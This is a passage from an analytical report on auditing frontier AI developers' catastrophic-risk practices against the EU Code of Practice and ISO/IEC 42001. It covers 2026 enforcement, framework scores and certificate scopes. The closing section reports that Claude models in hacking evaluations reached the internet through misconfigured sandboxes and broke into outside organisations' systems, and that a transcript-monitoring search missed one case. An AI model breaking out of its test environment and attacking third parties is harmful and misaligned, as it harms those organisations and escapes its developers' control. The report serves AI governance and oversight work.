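The provider sets the most important limits itself, but it has to justify them in writing to an authority that can ask for more. An ISO certification auditor may see similar reasoning but, unlike the authority, cannot fine the provider.

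### Legal position and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply to every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is available.

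Following the Code creates no presumption of conformity with the Act and is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", as Samwald and colleagues put it. The AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had followed every measure and still breached the Act. An auditor's opinion should therefore state that the developer follows the Code, not that it complies with Article 55.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the chapter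 affects far fewer companies than are listed.

The Code may still affect a company's dealings with the AI Office even if the company refuses to sign it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and he describes the AI Office's attitude rather than a legal rule. If his account is accurate, an auditor could reasonably use the Code to examine Meta as well.

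Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, an online explainer. Until then, an audit of all of a developer's models could include some that the legal duties do not yet cover.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can require information, evaluate models and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office uses these powers to enforce the AI Act rather than the Code, but it uses the Code to assess whether companies that rely on it comply with the Act.

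The AI Office sent the first wave of information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, although reports of them appeared in September. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. This is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the first use of the new powers without naming the companies. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than thirty providers, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. A second source would make that figure more reliable.

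The requests came soon after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. At a briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesperson mentioned the power to withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that both companies were under investigation (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

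Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use models. All three appear in the Code. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their practices.

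As of early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information", a spokesperson told Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. It had therefore not yet publicly decided whether any developer's safeguards were adequate, so auditors have no enforcement decision to use as a precedent.

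The cases may also show how far the Act extends. It exempts research activities, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Code is clearer because its signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. An auditor could therefore use the Code to examine a test that went wrong, even if the Commission had no power to punish the developer.

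The auditor would still have to choose the clause carefully. The security appendix requires sandboxes, which are closed environments for running a model, but its stated purpose is to stop a model from copying out its own weights. If a model broke out and attacked another company without taking its weights, the clauses on loss of control and on deciding whether further use is acceptable might fit better.

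Most of what the AI Office receives is the developers' own account of their work. Uuk describes an open letter in which the Future Society, two other civil society groups and several researchers and politicians argued that the EU should be able to verify providers' claims, for example about computing power and test results. An independent audit against the Code could verify some of those claims, but the Code doesn't provide for one.

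### The suitability test

An accountant could probably treat the Code as established criteria, because independent experts wrote it with input from many interested parties and the Commission endorsed it.

The safety and security chapter is far more relevant to an audit opinion on catastrophic risk than ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286. It applies to the models themselves, and a finding that a developer had skipped a full assessment before release would help a government or insurer decide what to do.

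The safety and security chapter is also much more complete, covering most of the subjects found in developers' safety frameworks. The main omission is the limit on each risk, which the developer sets. The Code also lacks rules for the assessment as a whole, one of the three types of provision that ISO/IEC recommends. It does not specify who should audit a signatory, how often, or what statement should follow the audit, so anyone commissioning an audit would have to write those rules. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these overlap with the Code, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might serve as evidence for parts of Commitment 8.

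Reliability is the chapter's weakest characteristic. Two auditors would agree on whether an incident report arrived within five days or whether a Model Report contained five samples, but they could easily disagree about whether a filter that blocks 95% of attempts to get help with a pathogen is "sufficiently robust". However, the chapter uses "will" for nearly every obligation and labels its examples as examples, so auditors should rarely have to argue about whether a sentence is a commitment.

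The Code's glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. This leaves the Code's neutrality open to question, because the companies under audit collectively influence the standard they must meet. If all of them abandoned an expensive test, the standard for best practice might drop. The requirement to use the state of the art limits this danger, because the glossary defines it as going beyond best practice and including research and governance as well as technology.

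The text is easy enough to understand, with a glossary and numbered measures. But as with the two standards, readers could mistake conformity for a finding of safety.

### Whether auditors can work with "appropriate"

Critics can fairly object that a requirement to do what is "appropriate" gives an auditor nothing to check. The glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which mostly replaces one judgement with another. A developer that had done very little could call its measures appropriate, and the auditor could offer only a different opinion.

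A requirement to take "appropriate" measures can still be auditable. EU data protection law also requires "appropriate" security measures, and authorities have fined companies that lacked them. The Code sometimes specifies a number for what is appropriate, such as 20 business days for testing. An auditor who found that outside evaluators had been given four days could reasonably demand an explanation. Developers must also be able to justify relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, so the auditor can examine their reasoning and compare it with what other developers do.

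But a data protection authority has the legal power to decide what "appropriate" means, subject to review by the courts, and its decisions guide later cases. A private auditor doesn't have that power, and so far has no decisions on the Code to follow. The objection is therefore serious for private audits until somebody provides a more exact reading.

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make application of the Code more consistent. It could agree, for instance, on how many outside evaluators are adequate for a given kind of model. Its members would then be helping to interpret their own obligations, so auditors would have reason to seek the AI Office's view as well as the companies'.

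The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, is more concrete. It interprets Commitment 8 based on its ordinary wording, the surrounding law and its purpose, and draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for all three of the commitment's measures and adds a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

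A checklist could make two auditors much more likely to agree on whether a developer has divided responsibilities properly. They could ask whether a named committee oversees systemic risk, whether the person monitoring risk also runs product development, and whether internal audit reports to somebody independent of both. But the checklist only makes recommendations, so an auditor recording a nonconformity would still have to cite Measure 8.1.

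Measure 8.1 was also a relatively easy place to start, because it already described arrangements that would fulfil it, and banks and other companies have long experience with risk committees and internal audit. Similar checklists for risk tiers and safety mitigations would better support an auditor's opinion on catastrophic risk, but there is much less existing practice to base them on. No older industry has settled how much laboratory help a model may give a novice, or how often a filter may fail to block that help.

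## Comparisons of standards with developers' catastrophic-risk commitments

The Code leaves the most important limits to developers, so an auditor who wants to judge those limits needs something to compare them with. Older industries have decades of written practice on managing risk, and frontier developers have their own safety frameworks. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the two in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mainly against four documents:

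- ISO 31000, general guidelines on managing risk in any organisation
- ISO/IEC 23894, which applies those guidelines to AI
- ISO/IEC Guide 51, on how people who write standards should deal with safety
- ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices

Ziosi and colleagues exclude ISO/IEC 42001 from their memo because it governs an organisation's processes overall, and risk management is only one of them. The memo is therefore only indirect evidence about an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It is still relevant because ISO/IEC 42001 refers companies to ISO/IEC 23894 for how to manage risk.

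An auditor could not simply use the four documents instead. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 only give guidance, and Guide 51 is for people who draft standards. Only ISO 14971 contains requirements that a company can fail to meet, and those apply only to medical devices.

### What standards and frameworks each lack

The most important difference is how a company decides that a risk is too high. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation setting risk criteria should consider how to define and measure an event's consequences and likelihood. Developers mostly use capability thresholds in their frameworks and rarely explain how likely or severe the resulting harm would be.

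Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, which limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. An auditor can compare an aircraft maker's failure analysis with that figure. A threshold such as "substantial help to novices" includes no comparable figure, so an auditor can't tell whether a developer's threshold for biology is as strict as its threshold for cyberattacks.

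The frameworks also tend not to define risk. ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. OpenAI uses marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, and several other developers seem to do the same without saying so. The choice matters because a model that helps novices make weapons could have a low marginal risk and still be very dangerous if three other companies already sell one like it.

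The standards are more thorough in several other respects. They call for an organisation to search for risks and record the limits of its knowledge, while most frameworks start from a fixed list of risks. They also call for top management to provide adequate resources, but most frameworks are unclear about this. ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating the differences. Meta and Anthropic also compare new models with earlier ones to decide how much testing the new models need, but it is unclear whether they examine the differences as carefully.

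Guide 51 ranks ways of reducing risk, with safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. For a frontier model, that might mean first removing dangerous virology from the training data, then adding a filter, and relying on a warning in the terms of use only as a last resort. Guide 51 also calls for evaluating risk both before and after safeguards, which few developers' frameworks do (Microsoft's is an exception).

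The developers' frameworks contain much that the standards lack. They name specific severe risks. Anthropic and Microsoft use a quick initial test to decide whether a model needs a full assessment, and Google DeepMind gives models extra tools during testing so that the results reflect what users could build. Other measures rarely found in the standards include releasing a model in stages, having outsiders attack its safeguards, and setting up channels for reporting incidents. The frameworks also change faster, since ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

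Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the strengths of existing standards and developers' frameworks, above all by linking capability thresholds to severity and likelihood. Their comparison is qualitative and covers only published documents, so it may miss practices that a developer follows internally but leaves out of its framework. It also uses version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company had replaced a month before the memo appeared.

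### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison, scoring twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a research organisation whose staff also helped write the memo, so the two studies are not fully independent.

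One criterion is whether the framework defines the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest standard, with five steps in between. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four dimensions of risk management. Two researchers produced the initial scores, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

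| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

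The last row shows what a developer would score if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion. That score is three times the overall median, so most developers could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

Anthropic's 34% is a score against a deliberately ambitious benchmark, which measures whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. The score is therefore not a measure of safety, and a developer could score well with thresholds that are far too high. The method also gives firm promises more credit than cautious wording. This is sensible if the framework is meant to hold the company accountable, but it penalises a developer that is honestly unsure what will work.

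The rankings are less reliable than the general finding. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in these rankings, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers companies' other safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Scores on individual criteria are more useful to an auditor than the totals. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. None scored above 10% on measurable limits for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). An auditor could therefore often check whether the right people made a decision, but not whether the safeguards had reached a stated level.

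ISO/IEC 42001 relies on the company to supply the limits, and developers' safety frameworks mostly don't contain them. This weakens the case for putting a safety framework inside an ISO/IEC 42001 management system.

Some developers commit to outside audits in their own policies. G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic's May 2025 policy provided for an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the twelve developers promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

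### Frameworks compared with the Code

Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but they did not match them to each other. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, sets the Code's governance measures beside the frameworks of five American developers but gives no scores. The measures cover decisions, challenge, audit, oversight, culture and transparency.

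The gaps are clearest on audit. Measure 8.1 of the Code provides for someone to give the board assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate. Meta's and xAI's frameworks mention no audit function, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's provide for security audits. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, but xAI's framework names no oversight body. xAI also reserves the right to release a model when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks a benchmark has identified.

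This comparison is probably too favourable to Google DeepMind, because several entries come from version 2.0 of its framework, which named three internal councils. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 (September 2025) replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

A gap in a published framework also does not prove that a company has breached the Code. Meta, for example, has not signed it. A signatory might assign responsibilities in an internal document, so an auditor would have to ask for internal documents before recording a nonconformity.

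In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), reviewers judged that companies' practices fell short of the Code, citing weak independent oversight and a lack of measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies in the summer 2026 edition earned better than a C+. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The index also counts documented harms and technical assessments, so an auditor could not turn a grade into a finding against any particular measure of the Code.

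### Coverage of the eight kinds of commitment

None of these studies compares all three documents with developers' commitments. The table below makes this comparison for the eight kinds of commitment found in safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists several of these, including the timing of evaluations, accountability and rules for updating the policy.

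"Required" means the document requires the thing itself, even if the company sets the level. "Process only" means it requires a process that might lead to it. The entries for EN 18286 apply only to high-risk AI systems. For a frontier model that is not part of such a system, every entry in that column would be "silent".

| Commitment | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
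| Capability thresholds | Process only: the company sets risk criteria | Process only: test plans need acceptance limits | Required: measurable tiers for four named risks |
| Scheduled evaluations | Process only: risk assessments at planned intervals | Process only: validation before release, against the system's own requirements | Required: full assessment before release, quick tests at trigger points |
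| Safeguards before release | Process only: the company chooses controls | Process only: controls for the risks that the provider identifies | Required: safeguards that withstand deliberate attack |
| Protection of model weights | Process only: the company may add controls | Process only: a procedure for meeting the Act's cybersecurity rules | Required: a minimum attacker and a list of measures |
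| Conditions for stopping | Process only: requirements before deployment | Process only: action when a risk proves unacceptable | Required: no development, release or use while risk is unacceptable |
| Rules for internal use | Process only: processes for responsible use | Silent | Process only: risk assessment throughout the model's life |
| Governance and exceptions | Required for roles and changes; exceptions only in guidance | Required for roles | Required: assigned responsibilities and a log of changes |
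| Outside review and incident reporting | Process only for incidents; silent on outside review | Required for incidents; silent on outside review | Required for both, with exceptions |

Internal use was the hardest row to grade. The Code bars a signatory from using a model whose risks it has found unacceptable, and this includes use by the signatory's own staff. But the Code doesn't specify who may work with an unreleased model, what they may do with it or who must approve. A commitment on internal use contains those rules, so "process only" seems the fairer grade.

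The Code often requires less than a developer has promised. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set how often evaluations must happen, measured both in months and in increases in computing power, and was the only framework to score 100% on that criterion. The Code lets developers choose their own trigger points. The Code goes further on safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists "potential safeguards" for a highly capable model without committing to them, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 describes measures that it "may include". The Code lets both companies choose their safeguards but requires that they work under attack.

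An auditor also has to establish which documents contain a company's promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Stelling and colleagues judged the framework less comprehensive than the policy. If a company submits one document to the AI Office and publishes stronger promises in another, an auditor who checks only the first could miss a broken promise in the second.

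### One promise under three documents

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon, unless outside testers find that the model's filter blocks at least 95% of their attempts to get such help. In January, a trial shows that novices do much better with the new model than with an internet search. On 20 February, the testers report that the filter blocks 80% of their attempts. The developer releases the model on 15 March.

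Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could demand the developer's risk criteria, the January risk assessment, the treatment plan with the managers' approval, the deployment requirements and the February test report. If the promise is part of the certified management system, breaking it is a clear nonconformity, because the developer did not implement a control it had chosen. But the auditors might not see the records until the next annual audit. If that took place in November, the model would have been available for eight months.

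If the developer had left its commitment out of the management system, the auditor could still ask for an impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse. The developer might produce one that describes the biological risk in detail and concludes that the managers accept it. The auditor would then probably have no nonconformity to record.

EN 18286 would not apply to the release of a general chatbot. If the developer also sold a hiring tool built on the same model, an auditor could ask how people might foreseeably misuse that tool. Such misuse could conceivably include an applicant asking the tool's chat window about pathogens, but an audit of the hiring tool would examine the chatbot only indirectly.

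EN 18286 would be far more useful if the developer applied it voluntarily and treated the promise as a requirement. The auditor could then demand a test plan with the 95% limit, a description of the test conditions detailed enough for others to repeat the test, and proof that validation was complete before release. The February report shows that the model failed, so the nonconformity would date from 15 March. But the standard sets no timetable for outside audits, so when the nonconformity was recorded would depend on the contract with the auditor.

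The Code would give an auditor the most evidence. Besides the framework and the outside testers' report, the auditor could ask for:

- the scenarios in which the model helps somebody make a weapon
- evidence that testers drew out the model's abilities as well as a real attacker could
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- the written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the safety margin

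An auditor could record a failure at several points. If the developer had no approved framework by 1 March, two weeks before release, that would be a nonconformity. On 15 March, the developer departed from its own framework, which the Code requires it to implement. If the framework uses the 95% limit to decide whether risk is acceptable, the developer also broke the rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk.

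Further failures could follow after release. The developer's report to the AI Office must describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which might include someone publishing a way around the filter. If that happened in May and the developer hadn't updated the report by September, an auditor could reasonably record another nonconformity, although the Code requires only that the update take "a reasonable amount of time".

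The result depends heavily on the 95% figure, which the developer chose to include. If the developer had promised only "appropriate safeguards", an auditor using the Code could still argue that the filter is not robust enough because it lets through one attempt in five, but the developer could answer that account monitoring compensates. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 would have even weaker grounds for objecting.

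The word "substantial" could be just as problematic, because its meaning depends on the baseline. The January trial compared the model with an internet search, but if novices can already get the same help from a competitor's model, the developer might argue that its own adds nothing. Meta's framework makes this argument easy because its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" the threat. The Code describes the risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors but does not specify a baseline.

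### Commitments that remain unaddressed

No outside body has set a threshold for any of these risks, and developers' definitions differ widely. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No developer in the SaferAI study stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability.

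The same problem weakens duties to stop. The Code's duty applies only when the risk is unacceptable under the developer's own criteria. In the frameworks, no commitment to halt development scored above 50%. OpenAI promises to halt further development at its critical capability threshold but does not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of more capable models if it lacked the required safeguards. In February 2026, version 3 of its policy removed its commitments to pause regardless of what competitors do, and Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change. Because Anthropic has signed the Code, it still has a duty not to proceed while its models' risks are unacceptable. An outside document can therefore preserve a duty that a company has removed from its own policy, though the company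 still decides what is acceptable.

Internal use is a large gap because a model can cause harm before it is sold outside the company. The Code requires quick tests during development, but it does not require a full assessment until the model is about to go on the market, unless something triggers one earlier. A developer could let thousands of automated agents work with a model for months before the AI Office received a report on it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a company's internal uses have a well-defined scope and context. That should make them easier to audit than the open-ended uses of a public model.

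Using AI internally to speed up AI research could shorten the time a developer has to prepare for the next dangerous capability. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor EN 18286 specifically addresses this use. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk and requires the report on each model to describe how the developer has used that model to develop others. It also requires an outline of the techniques that the developer intends to use over the next six months. But it does not specify how fast AI research must become before extra safeguards are required.

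OpenAI has written such a threshold. It applies when AI produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. Auditors might disagree about what counts as a generation, but they would have a number to start from. Google DeepMind has made its threshold less specific. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates".

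The Code is much stronger on the security of model weights, but it doesn't define levels of security that rise with a model's capabilities. The developer has to consider those capabilities when choosing which attackers to defend against. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a scale of security levels in a report that the Code treats as one possible reference. Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to those levels, so an auditor could check whether a model had the planned protection. OpenAI's framework scored only 10% on defining how much security is sufficient, although it describes its security measures for highly capable models in some detail.

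#### Clauses that let a developer relax its rules

Clauses that allow developers to change their commitments also limit how firm those commitments are. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0 of its own policy.

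These clauses are reasonable for each company alone. A developer that holds back while a competitor releases an equally dangerous model may lose customers without making anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made a similar point about fixed thresholds. But if several developers have such clauses, one company's decision to cut its safeguards can allow all the others to cut theirs. An auditor could then find that every company had followed its own framework while safety declined across the industry.

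A company can make some changes without a special clause by publishing a weaker version of its commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this change, or for several others at Google DeepMind.

Under the Code, the developer must log such a change, and the weaker framework must still be state of the art. But neither the Code nor the AI Act specifies what makes a practice state of the art, who must be involved in deciding, or how to settle competing claims, according to The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which introduces a policy memo on the subject. The memo proposes treating the state of the art as the product of a process involving a wide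 range of experts. If someone organised that process, auditors would have a reference other than the practices of the companies they are auditing.

### The danger of freezing immature science

A good argument against fixing these limits now is that nobody has decades of data on how AI models contribute to biological attacks, as the aviation industry has on engine failures. A committee might therefore choose the wrong test or the wrong level. If the limit were too strict, developers would withhold useful models, but if it were too lax, a developer could meet it, cite its certificate and stop looking for other dangers. Stelling and colleagues also report the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk.

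Even good thresholds can become outdated quickly. OpenAI uses the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, but this comparison will become less informative with each new model. A standard on ISO's five-year review cycle could easily contain thresholds for tests that every new model passes.

Judging by the SaferAI scores, this argument seems much stronger for some gaps than for others. On analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, combining the best provisions of all twelve frameworks yields a score of only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet. On governance, the combined score is 75% and the median is 20%, so good provisions exist but most developers have not adopted them. The need for better science is a poor reason for a frontier developer to lack a risk officer, a board committee on risk or internal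 audit.

The same applies to several of the gaps above. An outside document could now require staff to get written approval before giving an unreleased model internet access, and require the company to give notice before it weakens a safeguard. Neither rule depends on any unsettled measurement, and an auditor could check compliance with both from records.

A document could let each developer set its own thresholds but require it to state them as numbers, explain them and report every change. The Code already does part of this with its risk tiers. If it also required numerical limits for safeguards, an auditor could assess a filter like the one in the earlier example without relying on the developer to volunteer a figure. The developer could still choose a weak limit, but an insurer or a government could see it and compare it with other developers' limits.

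Frequent revision would reduce the risk that bad limits stay in place. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's drafters recommended reviewing its safety and security chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties for models with systemic risk. A document for so few companies can be more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 and should take less time to revise than an international standard.

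## Certificates held by frontier developers and later events at those companies

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can choose which of its activities to certify. Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft hold certificates, but OpenAI does not list one.

### Who holds a certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman, an American audit firm, issued it under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). According to Schellman (2024), the firm had become the first to get ANAB's accreditation for the standard less than four months earlier.

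Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. AWS's question-and-answer page, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, names Schellman as the certification body. Google followed in December. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, calls the certification accredited but doesn't name the certification body, and Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists what it now covers. Microsoft (2025) used Mastermind, a firm accredited by the International Accreditation Service (IAS), for its Copilot office assistants. Microsoft names the same firm for its certificate on two cloud products.

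| Company | Announced | Certification body (accreditor) | Scope as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | November 2024 | Schellman (ANAB) | "Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract, and Amazon Transcribe" |
| Google | 18 December 2024 | Not named | "Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, and Gemini (App)" |
| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | Schellman (ANAB) | "our AI management system" |
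| Microsoft | By March 2025 for Copilot | Mastermind (IAS) | "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat"; separately, "Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot" |
| OpenAI | None listed | – | – |

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which of its products are covered by outside security and privacy audits. The audits of its business products include ISO/IEC 27001 but not ISO/IEC 42001. If OpenAI held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it would probably list it there. Whether Meta, xAI and Mistral hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is unverified.

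None of the scope descriptions in the table mentions a safety framework, model training, or staff use of unreleased models. They mostly name products. Google's, for example, names the Gemini app rather than Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models and publishes the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's description is the least informative, because every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an AI management system. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers readers elsewhere for consumer products. This suggests that the commercial products are in scope, but it doesn't show that anything else is excluded.

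Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) offers a simple explanation for product-based scopes. Customers usually request the certificate, so companies generally limit the scope to the services those customers buy, although they can choose a wider one. For example, a bank that buys access to a chatbot wants to know how the supplier runs it, but has less reason to ask what the supplier's researchers do with next year's model.

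The certified scopes could still be broader than these descriptions. Schellman gives Anthropic as an example of an "AI producer", a company that designs and trains AI, and the standard requires a company to determine its role. If Anthropic's documents list that role for its Claude models, it would be hard to leave training out of the scope. But the rule that a scope must include all significant processes comes from ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. Auditors first certified Amazon and Google before that standard was published, and very probably Anthropic too.

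A certificate also does not pass from one company to another. AWS tells customers that building on its certified services does not make them certified "by association". Similarly, Amazon's certificate covers how it manages Bedrock, the service through which it sells other developers' models, but not how those developers trained the models.

### What a reader can learn

Customers who want to know the exact scope of Anthropic's certificate can look for it on the company's Trust Center, a website where it shares compliance material. Google directs readers to IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates. Anyone can also ask the certification body, which must say whether a given certificate is valid and what its scope is, under the certification rules that NABCB reproduces. The body can limit access only in exceptional cases, for example for security reasons.

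Almost everything else, including the statement of applicability, the nonconformities and the audit report, is confidential unless the client agrees to release it. Microsoft, for example, offers both the certificate and the audit report for its Copilot products on its compliance portal. An insurer or a large customer could reasonably ask other developers for the same documents and treat a refusal as a reason for caution.

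The nonconformities matter because a company can receive a certificate while some are still open. The certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before it grants the certificate, but for a minor one it only has to accept a plan for correction. Suppose auditors found that a developer had no record of one safety test out of forty and graded this as minor. The developer could be certified before fixing this, and its certificate would look the same as one from an audit that found no problems.

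Amazon's first annual follow-up audit, in November 2025, is the only one in this group with a published result. Patil reports that it ended with "no findings", which presumably means that the auditors recorded no nonconformities. This is mildly good news about Amazon, but a follow-up audit does not have to cover the whole management system, and Amazon's announcement does not list the parts the auditors examined.

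Developers sometimes describe their certificates more broadly. In its Transparency Hub, a summary of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2025) lists the certificate among its ways of assessing catastrophic and other risks, and writes that such certifications "provide independent validation of our risk frameworks". A reader could easily assume that these frameworks include the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes in the same document as a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The certificate would validate that policy only if the policy were part of the certified system and the auditors had checked whether Anthropic follows it.

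Certification bodies tend to make more modest claims about their certificates. EY CertifyPoint (2021) issued Google a certificate for ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and warned on it that the document was "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company. It cited as the reason the limits of auditing from samples, which apply equally to ISO/IEC 42001.

### The incidents at Anthropic

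Developers test how well their models can hack by giving them targets in a closed, simulated computer network. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that in three such tests, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation, a different one each time. In each case, the model had reached the internet from a test environment supplied by another company, or while interacting with one.

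Anthropic later explained that the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products. Such tests normally leave out these safeguards to measure what a model can do, so the closed environment was the main protection for outsiders.

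Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an AI-run search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

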